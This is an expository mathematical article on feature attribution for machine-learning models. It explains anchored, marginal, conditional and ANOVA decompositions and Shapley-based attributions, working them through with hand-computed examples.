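# Anchored decompositions of a model function, and averaging over baselines to obtain marginal and ANOVA attributions

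## Background: splitting a prediction into contributions of features

Feature attribution divides a model's prediction for one input among the features of that input. The model is a function f that takes d features and returns a number. For example, a lender's model takes an applicant's income, debts and other features and returns a probability of default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) phrases the user's question about such a prediction as "which features mattered, and by how much?" *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) mentions developers who want to debug a network, and a doctor who could judge a model's diagnosis better after seeing which part of the scan led to it.

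In a linear model f(x) = c + w1·x1 + w2·x2, the contribution of feature 1 is w1·(x1 − z1), the effect of moving from a reference value z1 to the actual value x1. The term w1·x1 alone won't do, because it can change when the predictions don't. If x1 is a temperature, for example, we can switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit and adjust w1 and c so that every prediction stays the same. This changes w1·x1 but not w1·(x1 − z1), as long as z1 is the same temperature on both scales. If the model also contains a product such as x1·x2, the effect of changing x1 depends on the value of x2, and we have to choose how to attribute the joint effect.

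### Removing a feature

An obvious way to measure what a feature contributes is to remove it and see how the prediction changes. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this idea to the way people assign blame. Someone who blames an outcome on a cause is implicitly comparing it with what would have happened without that cause. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, connect the idea to Mill's method of difference, from the philosophy of induction, and count 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. They also point out that most models accept only complete inputs, so one cannot simply withhold a feature. Every method therefore needs a rule for what the output should be when some features are missing.

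Let D = {1, …, d} be the set of all features, S the subset we keep, and −S the rest. Let x be the input to explain. A baseline is a second, fixed input z whose values replace those of the removed features. The mixed input (x_S, z_-S) takes the features in S from x and the others from z. For example, if x = (5, 6, 7), z = (0, 1, 0) and S = {1, 3}, the mixed input is (5, 1, 7). We write F_S(x) for the output after removing every feature outside S. Most methods define F_S by one of three rules.

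- The single-baseline rule sets the removed features to their values in z, so F_S(x) = f(x_S, z_-S).
- The marginal rule draws baselines Z from a probability distribution, regardless of the values of the kept features, and averages the outputs: F_S(x) = E[f(x_S, Z_-S)].
- The conditional rule averages over the values that the removed features take given the kept ones: F_S(x) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where X is a random input from the data.

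*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik et al., 2025) classifies explanation methods partly by which of these three rules they follow. Occlusion, which slides a grey patch across an image and records how the output changes, follows the single-baseline rule. KernelSHAP, which works for any model, follows the marginal rule.

If the baselines come from the data distribution and the features are independent, the marginal and conditional rules agree. Otherwise they can differ widely. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) gives the example f(x1, x2) = x1, where feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1 and both have mean zero. When feature 1 is removed and feature 2 is kept, a baseline of zero and the marginal average both give 0, but the conditional average gives x2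 because x1 equals x2. The conditional rule therefore assigns credit to a feature that the function never uses.

Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Someone looking for indirect influence through correlated features may want this answer, as Gevaert and Saeys concede. The other two rules also have a drawback, because they can require the model's output at inputs that never occur, in this example any input with x1 ≠ x2. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) repeats the usual slogans that marginal explanations are "true to the model" and conditional ones are "true to the data".

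### Additive decompositions

Removing features one at a time produces a list of differences, which need not add up to anything in particular. An additive decomposition accounts for the whole prediction. It writes f as a sum of components, one for each subset of the features:

f(x) = Σ g_S(x), summed over all subsets S of D,

where g_S depends only on the features in S. There are 2^d subsets, counting the empty one, so two features give four components and twenty features give 1,048,576. The component g_∅ is a constant. A component for one feature is a main effect, a component for two or more is an interaction, and the order of a component is the number of features in its subset.

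Many decompositions fit this definition. Take f(x) = x1 + x2·x3, again an example from Gevaert and Saeys, and write g_23 for the component of the subset {2, 3}. Here are two decompositions of it, with all components not listed equal to zero:

g_1 = x1 and g_23 = x2·x3

g_1 = 2·x1 and g_123 = x2·x3 − x1

Both add up to f. One could also put the whole function into g_123 and set every other term to zero, which is valid but uninformative. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, therefore call the problem of writing a function in this form under-determined.

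Every decomposition of x1 + x2·x3 needs a component that involves features 2 and 3 together, because otherwise the effect of changing x2 would not depend on x3. Gevaert and Saeys prove that every function has a unique smallest collection of such irreducible subsets, here {1} and {2, 3}. The definition does not determine how much of the function to assign to those subsets and how much to smaller or larger ones.

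### From a removal rule to components

A removal rule determines the components. The constant g_∅ is F_∅, the output with every feature removed. The main effect of feature 1 is F_1 − F_∅, where F_1 is the output with only feature 1 kept. In general, the component for a subset S is the output with only the features in S kept, minus the components for all proper subsets of S.

g_S(x) = F_S(x) − Σ g_T(x), summed over all T ⊂ S with T ≠ S

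Substituting the formula into itself until only the F's remain gives a direct expression:

g_S(x) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) F_T(x), summed over all T ⊆ S

Here |S| is the number of features in S, so the sign flips with each further feature that T leaves out. This is the inclusion-exclusion formula, the same bookkeeping that counts the members of overlapping sets without counting anyone twice. For two features it reads

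g_∅ = F_∅

g_1 = F_1 − F_∅

g_2 = F_2 − F_∅

g_12 = F_12 − F_1 − F_2 + F_∅

When the right-hand sides are added, F_∅ appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, and F_1 and F_2 each appear once with each sign. These terms cancel, leaving only F_12, which is the output with nothing removed, f(x). For d features, the term F_T enters the component of every S that contains T, with sign (−1)^(|S|−|T|). These signs sum to (1 − 1)^(d−|T|), which is zero unless T is all of D. The same argument, restricted to the subsets of a given S, shows that their components add up to F_S.

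The rule has to meet only two conditions: F_D must equal f, and F_S must not depend on the removed features. Some methods in use don't meet the second condition. Some, for example, remove pixels by blurring the image, but Covert and colleagues note that blurring leaves traces of those pixels, so that a mountain is still visible afterward.

The converse also holds, which explains where the surplus decompositions come from. Given any additive decomposition, let F_S be the sum of g_T over all T ⊆ S. This F_S satisfies both conditions, and applying the recipe to it returns the original components. Gevaert and Saeys prove this, and Bordt and von Luxburg have an equivalent theorem. Choosing a decomposition is therefore the same as choosing a removal rule, and the rule is usually easier to judge than the list of components. For example, the second decomposition of x1 + x2·x3 above corresponds to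 a rule under which keeping feature 1 alone yields 2·x1, and keeping features 2 and 3 yields 0, even though x2·x3 depends only on those two features. Hardly anyone would defend that as a way to remove features.

Game theorists call the g_S Harsanyi dividends, and combinatorialists call the map from F to g the Möbius transform. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) uses both terms. *GRANITE* (2026) uses the recursive form of the formula and allows various removal rules.

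### The Shapley attribution

A person cannot read a million components, and often wants one score per feature. The Shapley attribution gets there by dividing every component equally among the features in its subset:

φ_i(x) = Σ g_S(x) / |S|, summed over all S that contain i

Feature i's score is its whole main effect, plus half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. Each component other than g_∅ is divided fully among its features, so the scores add up to f(x) − F_∅, the difference between the prediction and the output with all features removed.

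Lloyd Shapley defined his value differently, for games in which players join a coalition. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a model, this means restoring the removed features one by one in random order and recording how much the output changes when feature i comes in. With two features the definitions agree after one line of algebra:

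φ_1 = g_1 + g_12/2 = (F_1 − F_∅) + (F_12 − F_1 − F_2 + F_∅)/2 = ½[(F_1 − F_∅) + (F_12 − F_2)]

The first bracket is the change when feature 1 enters before feature 2, and the second is the change when it enters after. The attribution is the average of these two changes.

This works for any d because the output F_T at each stage is the sum of the components for subsets of T, so g_S is added when the last member of S arrives. In a random order, each member of S is equally likely to arrive last, so each contributes g_S/|S| on average. Bordt and von Luxburg trace the formula to a 1997 paper by Michel Grabisch and list three later rediscoveries. In *PDD-SHAP*, Gevaert and Saeys (2022) derive it from Shapley's axioms rather than from random orders, and stress that it holds for any additive decomposition.

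Equal shares are only one convention for dividing an interaction. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two conventions on the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Raising either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the entire output of 1 is an interaction, and the Shapley attribution gives each feature ½. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes of the function along the straight line from baseline to input. Feature 1 is smaller along that line, so it gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

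A single score per feature also loses information that the components keep. If feature 1 has a main effect of 1 and an interaction of −2 with feature 2, its Shapley attribution is 1 − 2/2 = 0, the same as for a feature that the model ignores. More generally, Bordt and von Luxburg point out that different functions can share the same Shapley values, and that nobody can tell from the scores whether they came from main effects or from complicated interactions.

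### A running example

One function is small enough to work out by hand under every removal rule:

f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 + x2²

The two features are independent, and each is 0 or 2 with probability one half. We want to explain the prediction at x = (2, 2).

| x1 | x2 | f(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |

The amount to explain is the 8 in the last row. Raising x1 from 0 to 2 adds 4 to the output if x2 is 2 and nothing if x2 is 0, so the features interact and the removal rule will matter. One valid decomposition can be read off the formula, with x2² as the main effect of feature 2 and x1·x2 as the interaction, but there are many others. The table is enough to compute them at x, because x and every baseline from this distribution consist of 0s and 2s, so every mixed input is one of the four rows.

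## The anchored decomposition: components relative to one baseline

The single-baseline rule, F_S(x) = f(x_S, z_-S), produces the anchored decomposition. Inclusion-exclusion gives the constant, the main effect of a feature j, and the interaction of two features j and k:

g_∅ = f(z)

g_j(x) = f(x_j, z_-j) − f(z)

g_jk(x) = f(x_jk, z_-jk) − f(x_j, z_-j) − f(x_k, z_-k) + f(z)

The constant is the prediction at the baseline. The main effect of feature j is the change in the prediction when j alone moves from its baseline value to its actual value. The interaction between two features is the change when both move together, minus the changes when each moves alone. Higher-order components are likewise sums of predictions, with signs that alternate with the number of features moved.

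In the linear model c + w1·x1 + w2·x2, the main effect of feature 1 is w1·(x1 − z1) and the interaction is zero. Fumagalli and colleagues add a product w12·x1·x2 to this model. The interaction then becomes w12·(x1 − z1)·(x2 − z2), and the main effect of feature 1 gains the term w12·z2·(x1 − z1). The baseline therefore determines how much of the product goes into the main effects.

The definition requires only that f has a value at every mixed input, so f can be a neural network, a collection of decision trees or a lookup table. The features need not be independent, or even random, as Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020) point out in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*.

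### Where the decomposition comes from

Mase and colleagues trace the anchored decomposition back at least to Ilya Sobol' in 1969. Rabitz and Aliş (1999) developed it for chemistry in *General foundations of high-dimensional model representations*, where they argue that in most well-defined physical systems only low-order components should have much effect on the output. Chemists call it cut-HDMR, where HDMR stands for high-dimensional model representation. Griebel and Holtz (2010), in *Dimension-wise Integration of High-dimensional Functions with Applications to Finance*, describe it geometrically as building f from its values on the lines, planes and higher-dimensional slices that pass through the baseline parallel to the axes.

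Griebel and Holtz wanted to integrate functions with up to 512 variables. The ANOVA decomposition does not help in designing a method for this, because its constant term is the integral they wanted to compute. Anchored components can be computed using only the values of f at certain points.

The general theory is due to Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2010), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, who treat the anchored and ANOVA decompositions as two cases of one construction. It starts from d operators P_1, …, P_d, where P_j removes feature j from a function. In the anchored case, P_j simply sets feature j to its baseline value:

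(P_j f)(x) = f(z_j, x_-j)

P_j sets x_j to its baseline value z_j, so the result no longer depends on x_j. If f doesn't depend on x_j in the first place, P_j leaves f unchanged, so removing a feature twice is the same as removing it once. An operator with this property is called a projection. The projections also have to commute, meaning that the order in which we remove features makes no difference. They do, because setting x1 to z1 and then x2 to z2 gives the same result as setting x2 first.

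Write I for the operator that leaves a function unchanged. For each feature, I = P_j + (I − P_j), which splits f into what survives the removal of feature j and what disappears with it. Now do this for all the features at once:

f = (P_1 + (I − P_1)) · … · (P_d + (I − P_d)) f

Multiplying this out means picking either P_j or I − P_j from each factor. That gives 2^d terms, one for each subset S, where S contains the features for which we picked I − P_j:

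g_S = [product of (I − P_j) over all j in S] · [product of P_k over all k not in S] f

This product formula is the core of the theorem. If we expand the product of the factors I − P_j, we get the inclusion-exclusion formula, so the product, explicit and recursive forms all define the same components. In 2010 Kuo and colleagues described their explicit formula as new even for the anchored and ANOVA decompositions. Game theorists had long known the same formula for Harsanyi dividends, and Fumagalli and colleagues remark that both results follow from an inversion theorem that Gian-Carlo Rota published in 1964.

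In the running example, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 + x2², take the baseline (0, 0). Then P_1 f = x2² and P_2 f = 0, and the product formula gives

g_∅ = P_1 P_2 f = 0

g_1 = (I − P_1) P_2 f = 0

g_2 = (I − P_2) P_1 f = x2²

g_12 = (I − P_1)(I − P_2) f = x1·x2

This is the decomposition that one would read off the formula for f. Other baselines give different ones.

### Why there is only one

Since removing a feature twice is the same as removing it once, P_j(I − P_j) = 0. Every component g_S contains the factor I − P_j for each j in S, so applying P_j to g_S gives zero. In the anchored case, this means that g_S(x) = 0 whenever at least one feature in S equals its baseline value.

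No other additive decomposition has this property. Suppose f is the sum of some functions h_S, each depending only on the features in S, and each vanishing when any feature in S is at its baseline value. Pick a subset T and set every feature outside T to its baseline value. If S contains a feature outside T, h_S vanishes. If S lies inside T, h_S does not change. What remains is

F_T(x) = Σ h_S(x), summed over all S ⊆ T

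and these sums determine the h_S, by the same recursion as before. So h_S = g_S.

A component g_S must be zero whenever at least one feature in S equals its baseline value. *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (Owen, 2018) states this rule with the words "for any j", which a reader could take to mean that all the features in S must match. Requiring g_S to be zero only when they all match would not make the decomposition unique. With the baseline (0, 0), it would allow f = x1 to be split into g_1 = 2·x1 and g_12 = −x1, because −x1 is zero at (0, 0). The correct rule excludes this split because −x1 is not zero at every input with x2 = 0.

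### No component that the function does not need

Kuo and colleagues also prove that the decomposition is minimal. If f can be written as a sum in which no term involves all the features of some subset Z, then g_S = 0 for every S that contains Z.

The proof uses the product formula. If f is such a sum, each of its terms lacks at least one feature j of Z, so P_j leaves that term unchanged and I − P_j maps it to zero. If S contains Z, the formula for g_S includes the factor I − P_j for every j in Z, so every term vanishes and g_S = 0.

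Gevaert and Saeys use the function f(x) = x1 + x2 + x2·x3 at the input (3, 4, 5), with the baseline (0, 0, 0). The prediction is 27. Three features give eight components, but only three are nonzero: 3 for feature 1, 4 for feature 2, and 20 for features 2 and 3 together. Every interaction involving feature 1 is zero because x1 appears only in its own term.

Changing the baseline can move part of an interaction's value into the main effects of its features. When the baseline changes to (0, 0, 1), the main effect of feature 2 rises from 4 to 8 and its interaction with feature 3 falls from 20 to 16. Both decompositions are minimal, because minimality does not determine how large a necessary component should be.

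The conditional decomposition is not minimal. In the earlier example of f(x1, x2) = x1 with a copied feature, it has main effects x1 and x2 and an interaction of −x1, although the function uses only x1. Gevaert and Saeys show that a linear decomposition is minimal exactly when removing a feature that the function ignores never changes anything. The conditional rule does not meet this condition because the copy carries information about the original.

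### Integrals and Taylor series

For a smooth function there is another way to see what a component measures. (I − P_j)f is the change in f as feature j moves from z_j to x_j, and a change is the integral of a slope. Doing this for every feature in S turns the product formula into

g_S(x) = ∫ ∂_S f(t_S, z_-S) dt_S, over the box between z_S and x_S

where ∂_S differentiates once with respect to each feature in S. *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* (2024) contains a proof. The sign flips once for each feature whose actual value lies below its baseline value.

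In the running example, the mixed derivative with respect to x1 and x2 is 1 everywhere. The interaction is therefore the signed area of the rectangle with opposite corners at z and x, which is 4 for the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 2). If x and z agree in either feature, the rectangle has no area and the interaction is zero. With feature 1 held at z1, the slope in x2 is z1 + 2·x2. Integrating this slope from 0 to 2 gives a main effect for feature 2 of 4 if z1 = 0, and 8 if z1 = 2.

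The smoothness condition matters because many neural networks are piecewise linear. Their mixed derivatives are zero wherever they exist, yet these networks have interactions. For example, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) equals 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners of the unit square, so with the baseline (0, 0) the whole output of 1 is an interaction, which comes entirely from the kink. The difference formula gives this interaction correctly, but the integral of ordinary mixed derivatives gives zero.

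If f equals its Taylor series around z, the series sorts itself into anchored components. Each term of the series is a constant times powers of the differences x_j − z_j. Collect all the terms that contain exactly the features in S, and their sum is g_S(x). Around the baseline (2, 0), for instance, the running example becomes

f = 2·x2 + x2² + (x1 − 2)·x2

The first two terms make up the main effect of feature 2, and the last is the interaction. Fumagalli and colleagues prove the general statement by showing that the anchored components equal the "Taylor interactions" that Deng and colleagues used to unify most of the popular gradient-based attribution methods. A component can contain infinitely many Taylor terms, but the difference formula gives their sum from a finite number of model outputs.

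### One prediction and four baselines

For a general baseline, the components of the running example are

g_∅ = z1·z2 + z2²

g_1 = z2·(x1 − z1)

g_2 = z1·(x2 − z2) + x2² − z2²

g_12 = (x1 − z1)·(x2 − z2)

Here are their values at x = (2, 2) for each of the four possible baselines, followed by the Shapley attributions.

| Baseline | Constant | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Interaction | Shapley, feature 1 | Shapley, feature 2 |
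|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four components add up to 8 in every row, but the rows divide the 8 very differently. With baseline (0, 0), feature 2 alone produces half of the prediction, and the other half requires both features. With baseline (0, 2), feature 1 explains everything above the constant, and somebody who saw only this row would think that feature 2 hardly mattered. With baseline (2, 0), feature 2 gets all 8. Half of that comes from the product x1·x2, which counts as an effect of x2 because x1 is already 2 in the baseline. The last baseline is the input itself, so the constant is 8 and the other components are zero.

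Each row correctly explains why the prediction is 8 rather than f(z), but for a different baseline z. The interaction column is the easiest to misread. The interaction is zero in three of the four rows, but for every baseline, the function (x1 − z1)·(x2 − z2) is nonzero at some inputs, so a zero interaction at one input is no evidence that the model treats the features separately.

### Baseline Shapley values

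The last two columns of the table contain what Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley values. They objected that many different methods claimed to compute *the* Shapley value of a prediction, all citing the theorem that the Shapley value is the only fair way to divide the proceeds of a game. But the theorem applies to a game that has already been defined, and each removal rule turns a model into a different game, so we can't use the theorem to choose a rule.

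So Sundararajan and Najmi looked for conditions stated in terms of the model f itself. The attributions should be linear in f, and a feature that f ignores should get zero. Changing a feature's units or zero point should not change the attributions. If f never decreases in a feature, then raising that feature's value should never lower its attribution. If f treats two features alike, and the two have the same actual value and the same baseline value, they should get equal attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi also treat it as part of the problem that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(z). Without this requirement, a method that gives every feature zero would satisfy all the other conditions. Up to minor technical conditions, they prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that meets all these requirements.

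The proof reduces the problem to cost sharing, a problem from economics in which several parties divide the cost of meeting their demands. Shifting and flipping the features makes every baseline value 0 and every actual value non-negative. Adding a steep enough linear function to f makes the sum increase in every feature. This produces a pair of cost-sharing problems, so the uniqueness theorem that Friedman and Moulin proved for such problems in 1999 applies here too.

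If we replace the monotonicity condition with one about proportional shares, the only remaining method is integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods on (x1 + x2)³ at the input (5, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, and integrated gradients gives 180 and 36. In the anchored decomposition, the main effects are 125 and 1, and the interaction is 90. Both methods give each feature its own main effect. Baseline Shapley divides the 90 into 45 and 45, while integrated gradients divides each Taylor term in proportion to the powers in it, so feature 1 gets two thirds of 3·x1²·x2 and one third of 3·x1·x2², or 55 in total. The methods differ only in how they divide interactions, and it is reasonable to be unsure which division is fairer.

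In another comparison, they incorrectly give the Baseline Shapley values for min(x1, x2) at (5, 1) with the baseline (0, 0) as 2.5 and −1.5. By their own definition both are ½, as in the earlier example with this function.

Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients, and the fitted model used only three of the features. The other seven still had nonzero conditional Shapley values, but their baseline Shapley values were all zero. By minimality, any feature that a model ignores has a baseline Shapley value of zero.

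### A feature at its baseline value

Because a component is zero when any of its features equals its baseline value, a feature with x_j = z_j gets no main effect and no share of any interaction. This happens to feature 1 in the running example when the baseline is (2, 0), even though setting x1 to 0 would cut the prediction from 8 to 4.

Gevaert and Saeys illustrate the point with max(x1, x2) and a baseline of zeros. At the input (0, 2), feature 1 equals its baseline value, so it counts as absent and its attribution is 0. At (1, 2), the prediction is still 2, and removing feature 1 alone doesn't change it. But feature 1 now has a main effect of 1 and an interaction of −1 with feature 2, so its Shapley attribution is ½.

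An average baseline can cause the same problem as a zero baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses a person's height and weight. If the baseline is the average person, both features get zero attribution for someone of average height and weight. An all-zeros baseline has another problem, since what zero means can be arbitrary. If the model codes gender as 0 or 1, the attribution to gender depends on which gender is coded as 0, but it does not with an average baseline. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), which deals with a standard kind of neural network, calls the difficulty with zeros the "zero-baseline insensitivity problem".

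Strictly speaking, the zero is correct, because the feature's actual value equals its baseline value. It becomes misleading when someone takes it to mean that the model does not use the feature.

Sundararajan and Najmi use this effect to focus an explanation on what a person can change. Someone who has been refused a loan can finish high school but can't become younger, so they suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age, which gives age an attribution of zero. But a lender could use the same baseline to hide a model's penalty on older applicants, and every number in the explanation would still be correct. Readers therefore need to see the baseline as well.

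### Equal features with unequal scores

Gevaert and Saeys point out that two features with equal input values can receive different attributions even when the function is symmetric in them. For f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, feature 1 gets x1 − z1 and feature 2 gets x2 − z2, so when x1 = x2 the attributions differ whenever the baseline values z1 and z2 differ. The Shapley value still satisfies its symmetry axiom, because the axiom applies to players in the game, and different baseline values make the two players different.

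Whether this is a defect is debatable. Suppose f adds up a student's marks in two exams, the student scored 70 in both, and the baseline is the class average, which was 50 in the first exam and 65 in the second. The attributions are 20 and 5. They seem to explain sensibly why the student did better than average, since 70 was a much better result in the first exam, which was harder. But they would be a poor account of how the total depends on the two marks, because each point counts the same in either exam. Sundararajan and Najmi avoid the conflict by requiring equal attributions only if the baseline values are equal too.

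### When a natural baseline exists

A single baseline is easiest to justify when removing a feature has an obvious meaning. Owen mentions functions with a huge or even infinite number of inputs, where each evaluation can change only finitely many inputs from a default value, so that default is the natural baseline. *Infinite-dimensional integration and the multivariate decomposition method* (2015) deals with such a case, where f can be computed only if all but finitely many inputs are 0. Zero is also a natural baseline for a spam filter whose features count the words in a message, because it means that the word does not occur, and every mixed input is the same message with some of its words deleted.

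For many features no such value exists. An age of zero describes a newborn, and the average age is another person's age. Black is a color like any other, so a black baseline gives no credit to the black parts of an image. Sundararajan and Najmi add that the mixed inputs are unrealistic because they combine black pixels with pixels from the original image. The straight path used by integrated gradients at least passes through darker versions of the same image.

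Mase and colleagues raise this objection for tabular data. Combining the values of two patients can produce a patient whose systolic blood pressure is lower than the diastolic, or whose average blood oxygen is below the minimum. Combining two people's records can put a birth date after a graduation, and combining one house's latitude with another's longitude can place a house in a lake. A baseline of feature averages may itself be impossible, since the average of a yes-or-no feature is usually a fraction. Few or no such inputs appear in the training data, so nothing has kept the model's outputs on them reasonable, but the components are computed from those outputs.

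Mase and colleagues propose an alternative, cohort Shapley, that uses only data from real people. To keep a feature, it averages the predictions for everyone who resembles the person whose prediction is being explained in that feature. Like conditional methods, it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Mase and colleagues expect that people will have to consider several methods in practice.

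A less drastic response is to keep the single-baseline rule but average its attributions over baselines. When no choice of baseline is compelling, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest drawing the baseline at random from a distribution and taking the expected attribution.

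## The marginal and ANOVA decompositions: components relative to a distribution

The marginal decomposition follows from the marginal rule, F_S(x) = E[f(x_S, Z_-S)], which averages the output over random baselines Z instead of using one fixed baseline z. In practice the baseline distribution is often a sample of rows from the training data. Inclusion-exclusion gives the components, which are also the averages of the anchored components over the same distribution. The constant and the main effects are

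g_∅ = E[f(Z)]

g_j(x) = E[f(x_j, Z_-j)] − E[f(Z)]

The constant is now the average prediction. The main effect of feature j is how much the average prediction would change if every baseline had the value x_j for that feature.

Data analysts have plotted main effects of this kind since 2001, when Jerome Friedman proposed the partial dependence curve. To draw one, we set feature j to the same value in every row of a dataset, average the predictions, and repeat for other values. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) point out in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* that the height of the curve is g_∅ + g_j, so subtracting the average prediction leaves the marginal main effect. The curve is an average of separate curves, one for each row. In the running example, f = x1·x2 + x2², the curves for feature 1 have slope 0 in rows with x2 = 0 and slope 2 in rows with x2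 = 2. The partial dependence curve has slope 1, which is not the slope in any row.

Hiabu and colleagues also use the decomposition to edit models. The components for subsets of S add up to F_S, so dropping every component that involves gender leaves the prediction averaged over gender.

### Independent features

In the running example each feature is 0 or 2 with probability one half, independently of the other. The average of Z_j is 1 and the average of Z_j² is 2, so

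F_∅ = 1 + 2 = 3

F_1 = x1 + 2

F_2 = x2 + x2²

and the components are

g_∅ = 3

g_1 = x1 − 1

g_2 = x2² + x2 − 3

g_12 = (x1 − 1)·(x2 − 1)

At x = (2, 2) their values are 3, 1, 3 and 1, which add up to 8. The Shapley attributions are 1.5 for feature 1 and 3.5 for feature 2.

Each of these components, apart from the constant, averages to zero. The main effect of feature 1 is −1 or 1, and that of feature 2 is −3 or 3. The interaction averages to zero over x1 whatever the value of x2, and over x2 whatever the value of x1. To see why this holds for every f, let P_j average a function over feature j:

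(P_j f)(x) = E[f(Z_j, x_-j)]

Averaging over the same feature twice is the same as averaging once, and the order of two averages doesn't matter. If the features are independent, averaging over several features one after another also gives the same result as averaging over them jointly. The theorem of Kuo and colleagues on commuting projections therefore applies, and P_j g_S = 0 for every feature j in S. This means that a component averages to zero over each of its own features, whereas with a single baseline it meant that a component vanishes when one of its features equals its baseline value.

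It follows that the components are uncorrelated. Take two different subsets S and T. At least one feature j belongs to one of them and not the other, say to S. Then g_T doesn't depend on x_j, so if we average the product g_S·g_T over x_j first, g_T acts as a constant and g_S averages to zero. The average of the whole product is therefore zero. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances, so

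Var f(X) = Σ Var g_S(X), summed over all nonempty subsets S

In the example, the component variances are 1, 9 and 1, which add up to 11. This equals the variance of the four predictions 0, 4, 0 and 8. Their mean is 3, and their squared deviations are 9, 1, 9 and 25, which average 11.

The ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition is named for this split of the variance. A component's share of the total variance is its Sobol' index, so the main effect of feature 2 has an index of 9/11. The superset variance of S is the sum of the variances of all components whose subsets contain S. It is 1 + 1 = 2 for feature 1, 9 + 1 = 10 for feature 2, and 1 for the pair.

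The decomposition goes back to Hoeffding's 1948 paper *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, which studies statistics computed by applying a function to every small group of observations in a sample and averaging the results. Sobol′ (2001) defines the ANOVA decomposition by the zero averages and derives the orthogonality from them. In his early papers he called it a decomposition into summands of different dimensions.

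Requiring the components to be orthogonal to one another does not make the decomposition unique. If f = x1, we could put all of f into g_12 and set every other component to zero, and the components would be orthogonal because all but one are zero. To exclude this, g_12 has to be orthogonal to every function of x1 alone and to every function of x2 alone. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, list two conditions, either of which is supposed to make the decomposition unique. One is that each component averages to zero over its own features. The other is that the components are orthogonal to one another, which is too weak as they write it.

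### When one feature copies the other

If x1 always equals x2, only (0, 0) and (2, 2) occur, each with probability one half. Each feature keeps the same marginal distribution, so F_1 and F_2 do not change and are still 4 and 6 at x = (2, 2). But the average prediction is now the mean of 0 and 8, so F_∅ rises from 3 to 4. F_∅ is added in the constant and the interaction and subtracted in the main effects, so the components at (2, 2) change from 3, 1, 3 and 1 to 4, 0, 2 and 2.

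The main effect of feature 1 is now x1 − 2, which is −2 or 0. It averages −1 because the partial dependence curve, x1 + 2, averages 3 and we subtract the average prediction, which is 4. The main effect is therefore 0 at x1 = 2, even though the curve is 2 higher there than at x1 = 0.

One step of the proof for independent features fails here. Averaging f over feature 1 gives x2² + x2, and averaging that over feature 2 gives 3. The opposite order also gives 3, so P_1 and P_2 still commute. But averaging over both features jointly gives 4, because joint draws never produce the combinations (0, 2) and (2, 0), which the separate averages include. Applying both P_1 and P_2 is therefore no longer the same as removing both features under the marginal rule, so the uniqueness theorem does not apply to the marginal decomposition. If we apply the theorem to P_1 and P_2 anyway, we get 3, 1, 3 and 1 again,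 the ANOVA components for independent features with the same individual distributions.

The variances of the components no longer sum to the variance of f either. The main effects have variances 1 and 9, and the interaction has variance 0 because it equals 2 at both inputs that occur. These sum to 10, but the variance of f is 16. The remaining 6 is twice the covariance of the two main effects, which now rise and fall together.

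The condition that replaces the zero averages lets individual components have nonzero averages, but when we average f over any group of features jointly, the components that involve at least one feature in the group must sum to zero. Hiabu and colleagues found this condition and proved that exactly one decomposition, the marginal one, meets it. In the example, averaging over feature 1 turns g_1 into −1 and g_12 into 1, which sum to zero.

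### The conditional components

The copy has a larger effect under the conditional rule. If we keep x1 = 2, then x2 must also be 2, so F_1 = 8. Likewise, F_2 = 8. The constant and both main effects are therefore 4, and the interaction is 8 − 8 − 8 + 4 = −4. Either feature alone determines the prediction, so each main effect equals the full difference of 4 between the prediction and the average. The interaction subtracts the 4 that the main effects count twice.

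| Features | Rule | Constant | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Interaction | Shapley, feature 1 | Shapley, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | marginal or conditional | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| x1 = x2 | marginal | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| x1 = x2 | conditional | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |

Conditional main effects always average to zero, because the average of E[f(X) | X_1] is the average of f. But they do not split the variance of f. In the example, the two main effects and the interaction each have variance 16, for a total of 48, which is three times the variance of f.

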